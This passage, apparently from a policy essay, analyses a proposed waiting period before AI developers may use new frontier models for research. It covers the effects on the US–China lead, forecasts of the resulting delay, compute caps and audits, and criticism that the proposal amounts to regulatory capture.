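| 1 | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| 2 | Month 9 | Month 10 | Month 13 | Month 12 |
| 3 | Month 10.5 | Month 12.5 | Month 15.5 | Month 13.5 |
| 4 | Month 11.3 | Month 14 | Month 17 | Month 14.3 |
| 5 | Month 11.6 | Month 15 | Month 18 | Month 14.6 |

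If both wait, the lag stays at three months, but the capability gap grows more slowly. After eleven and a half months, the leader has finished two models and the follower has finished one. Without the rule, the leader would have finished four by then, and the follower would still have finished only one.

If only the leader waits, the follower finishes the fifth model about 11 days before the leader does. If only the follower waits, its lag grows to more than six months by the fifth model. Waiting therefore sets an honest developer back very little at first and a great deal later, when cheating is also most tempting.

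The example assumes that research accelerates very steeply. With slower acceleration, a new model is only slightly better at research than the old one, so a developer loses less progress by waiting to use it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same forecasting model and estimate a delay of about four months for superhuman AI. They think this is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

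Lifland estimates that if a country was six months ahead and its companies waited while its rival's did not, its lead would be about four months when AI research was fully automated. The lead would shrink to between one and two and a half months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that the follower might slow down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal.

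More chips could also make up for some of the delay. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good AI. At that speed, the American developer would make up a two-month delay in a little over two months, provided the follower learned nothing from the leader. It would take longer if followers keep copying as well as they have so far.

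The wording of the rule also matters. Anthropic has begun to wait voluntarily, but only for 14 days and only after training a model that advances the frontier. Under such a rule, a follower that only matched the leader's previous model would never have to wait, so the lead would shrink even if everyone obeyed. And if the leader could sell a model during the wait, a foreign rival could use it for research before the leader was allowed to. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes delays that cover only a company's own use from those that also cover outside use.

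Someone also has to catch cheats, because a company could secretly run its new model on chips that nobody monitors. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants companies to report how they use their computing power and independent auditors to check the reports. Larsen and Dean would go further by limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of each company's computing power. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The limit would slow every company, but the one with the most chips could still do the most research.

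### Who gains from the rules

Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told him to go ahead with one and to stop pretending he needed anyone else's permission (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Even some people who want regulation worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier proposals partly because Amodei made them while Anthropic was winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

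The waiting period is weak evidence for this charge. In the example above, a wait that everyone obeys doesn't put the leader further ahead in time, and it shrinks the leader's capability advantage while the race continues. Anthropic also delayed a large training run by at least six weeks without asking its rivals to do the same. But after recommending that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, it chose to wait 14 days itself, so it hasn't given up much of its lead.

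The criticism is more convincing for the other requirements. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators could cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they might keep new competitors out unless the law applied only to the most capable models.

The government might also abuse the rules. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that badly designed powers could let it slow every company except one it favoured. Amodei wants a fixed procedure for blocking models, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The June restrictions on Anthropic make that a reasonable demand. A qualified agency that could lengthen one company's wait might affect who leads more than any company's own research.
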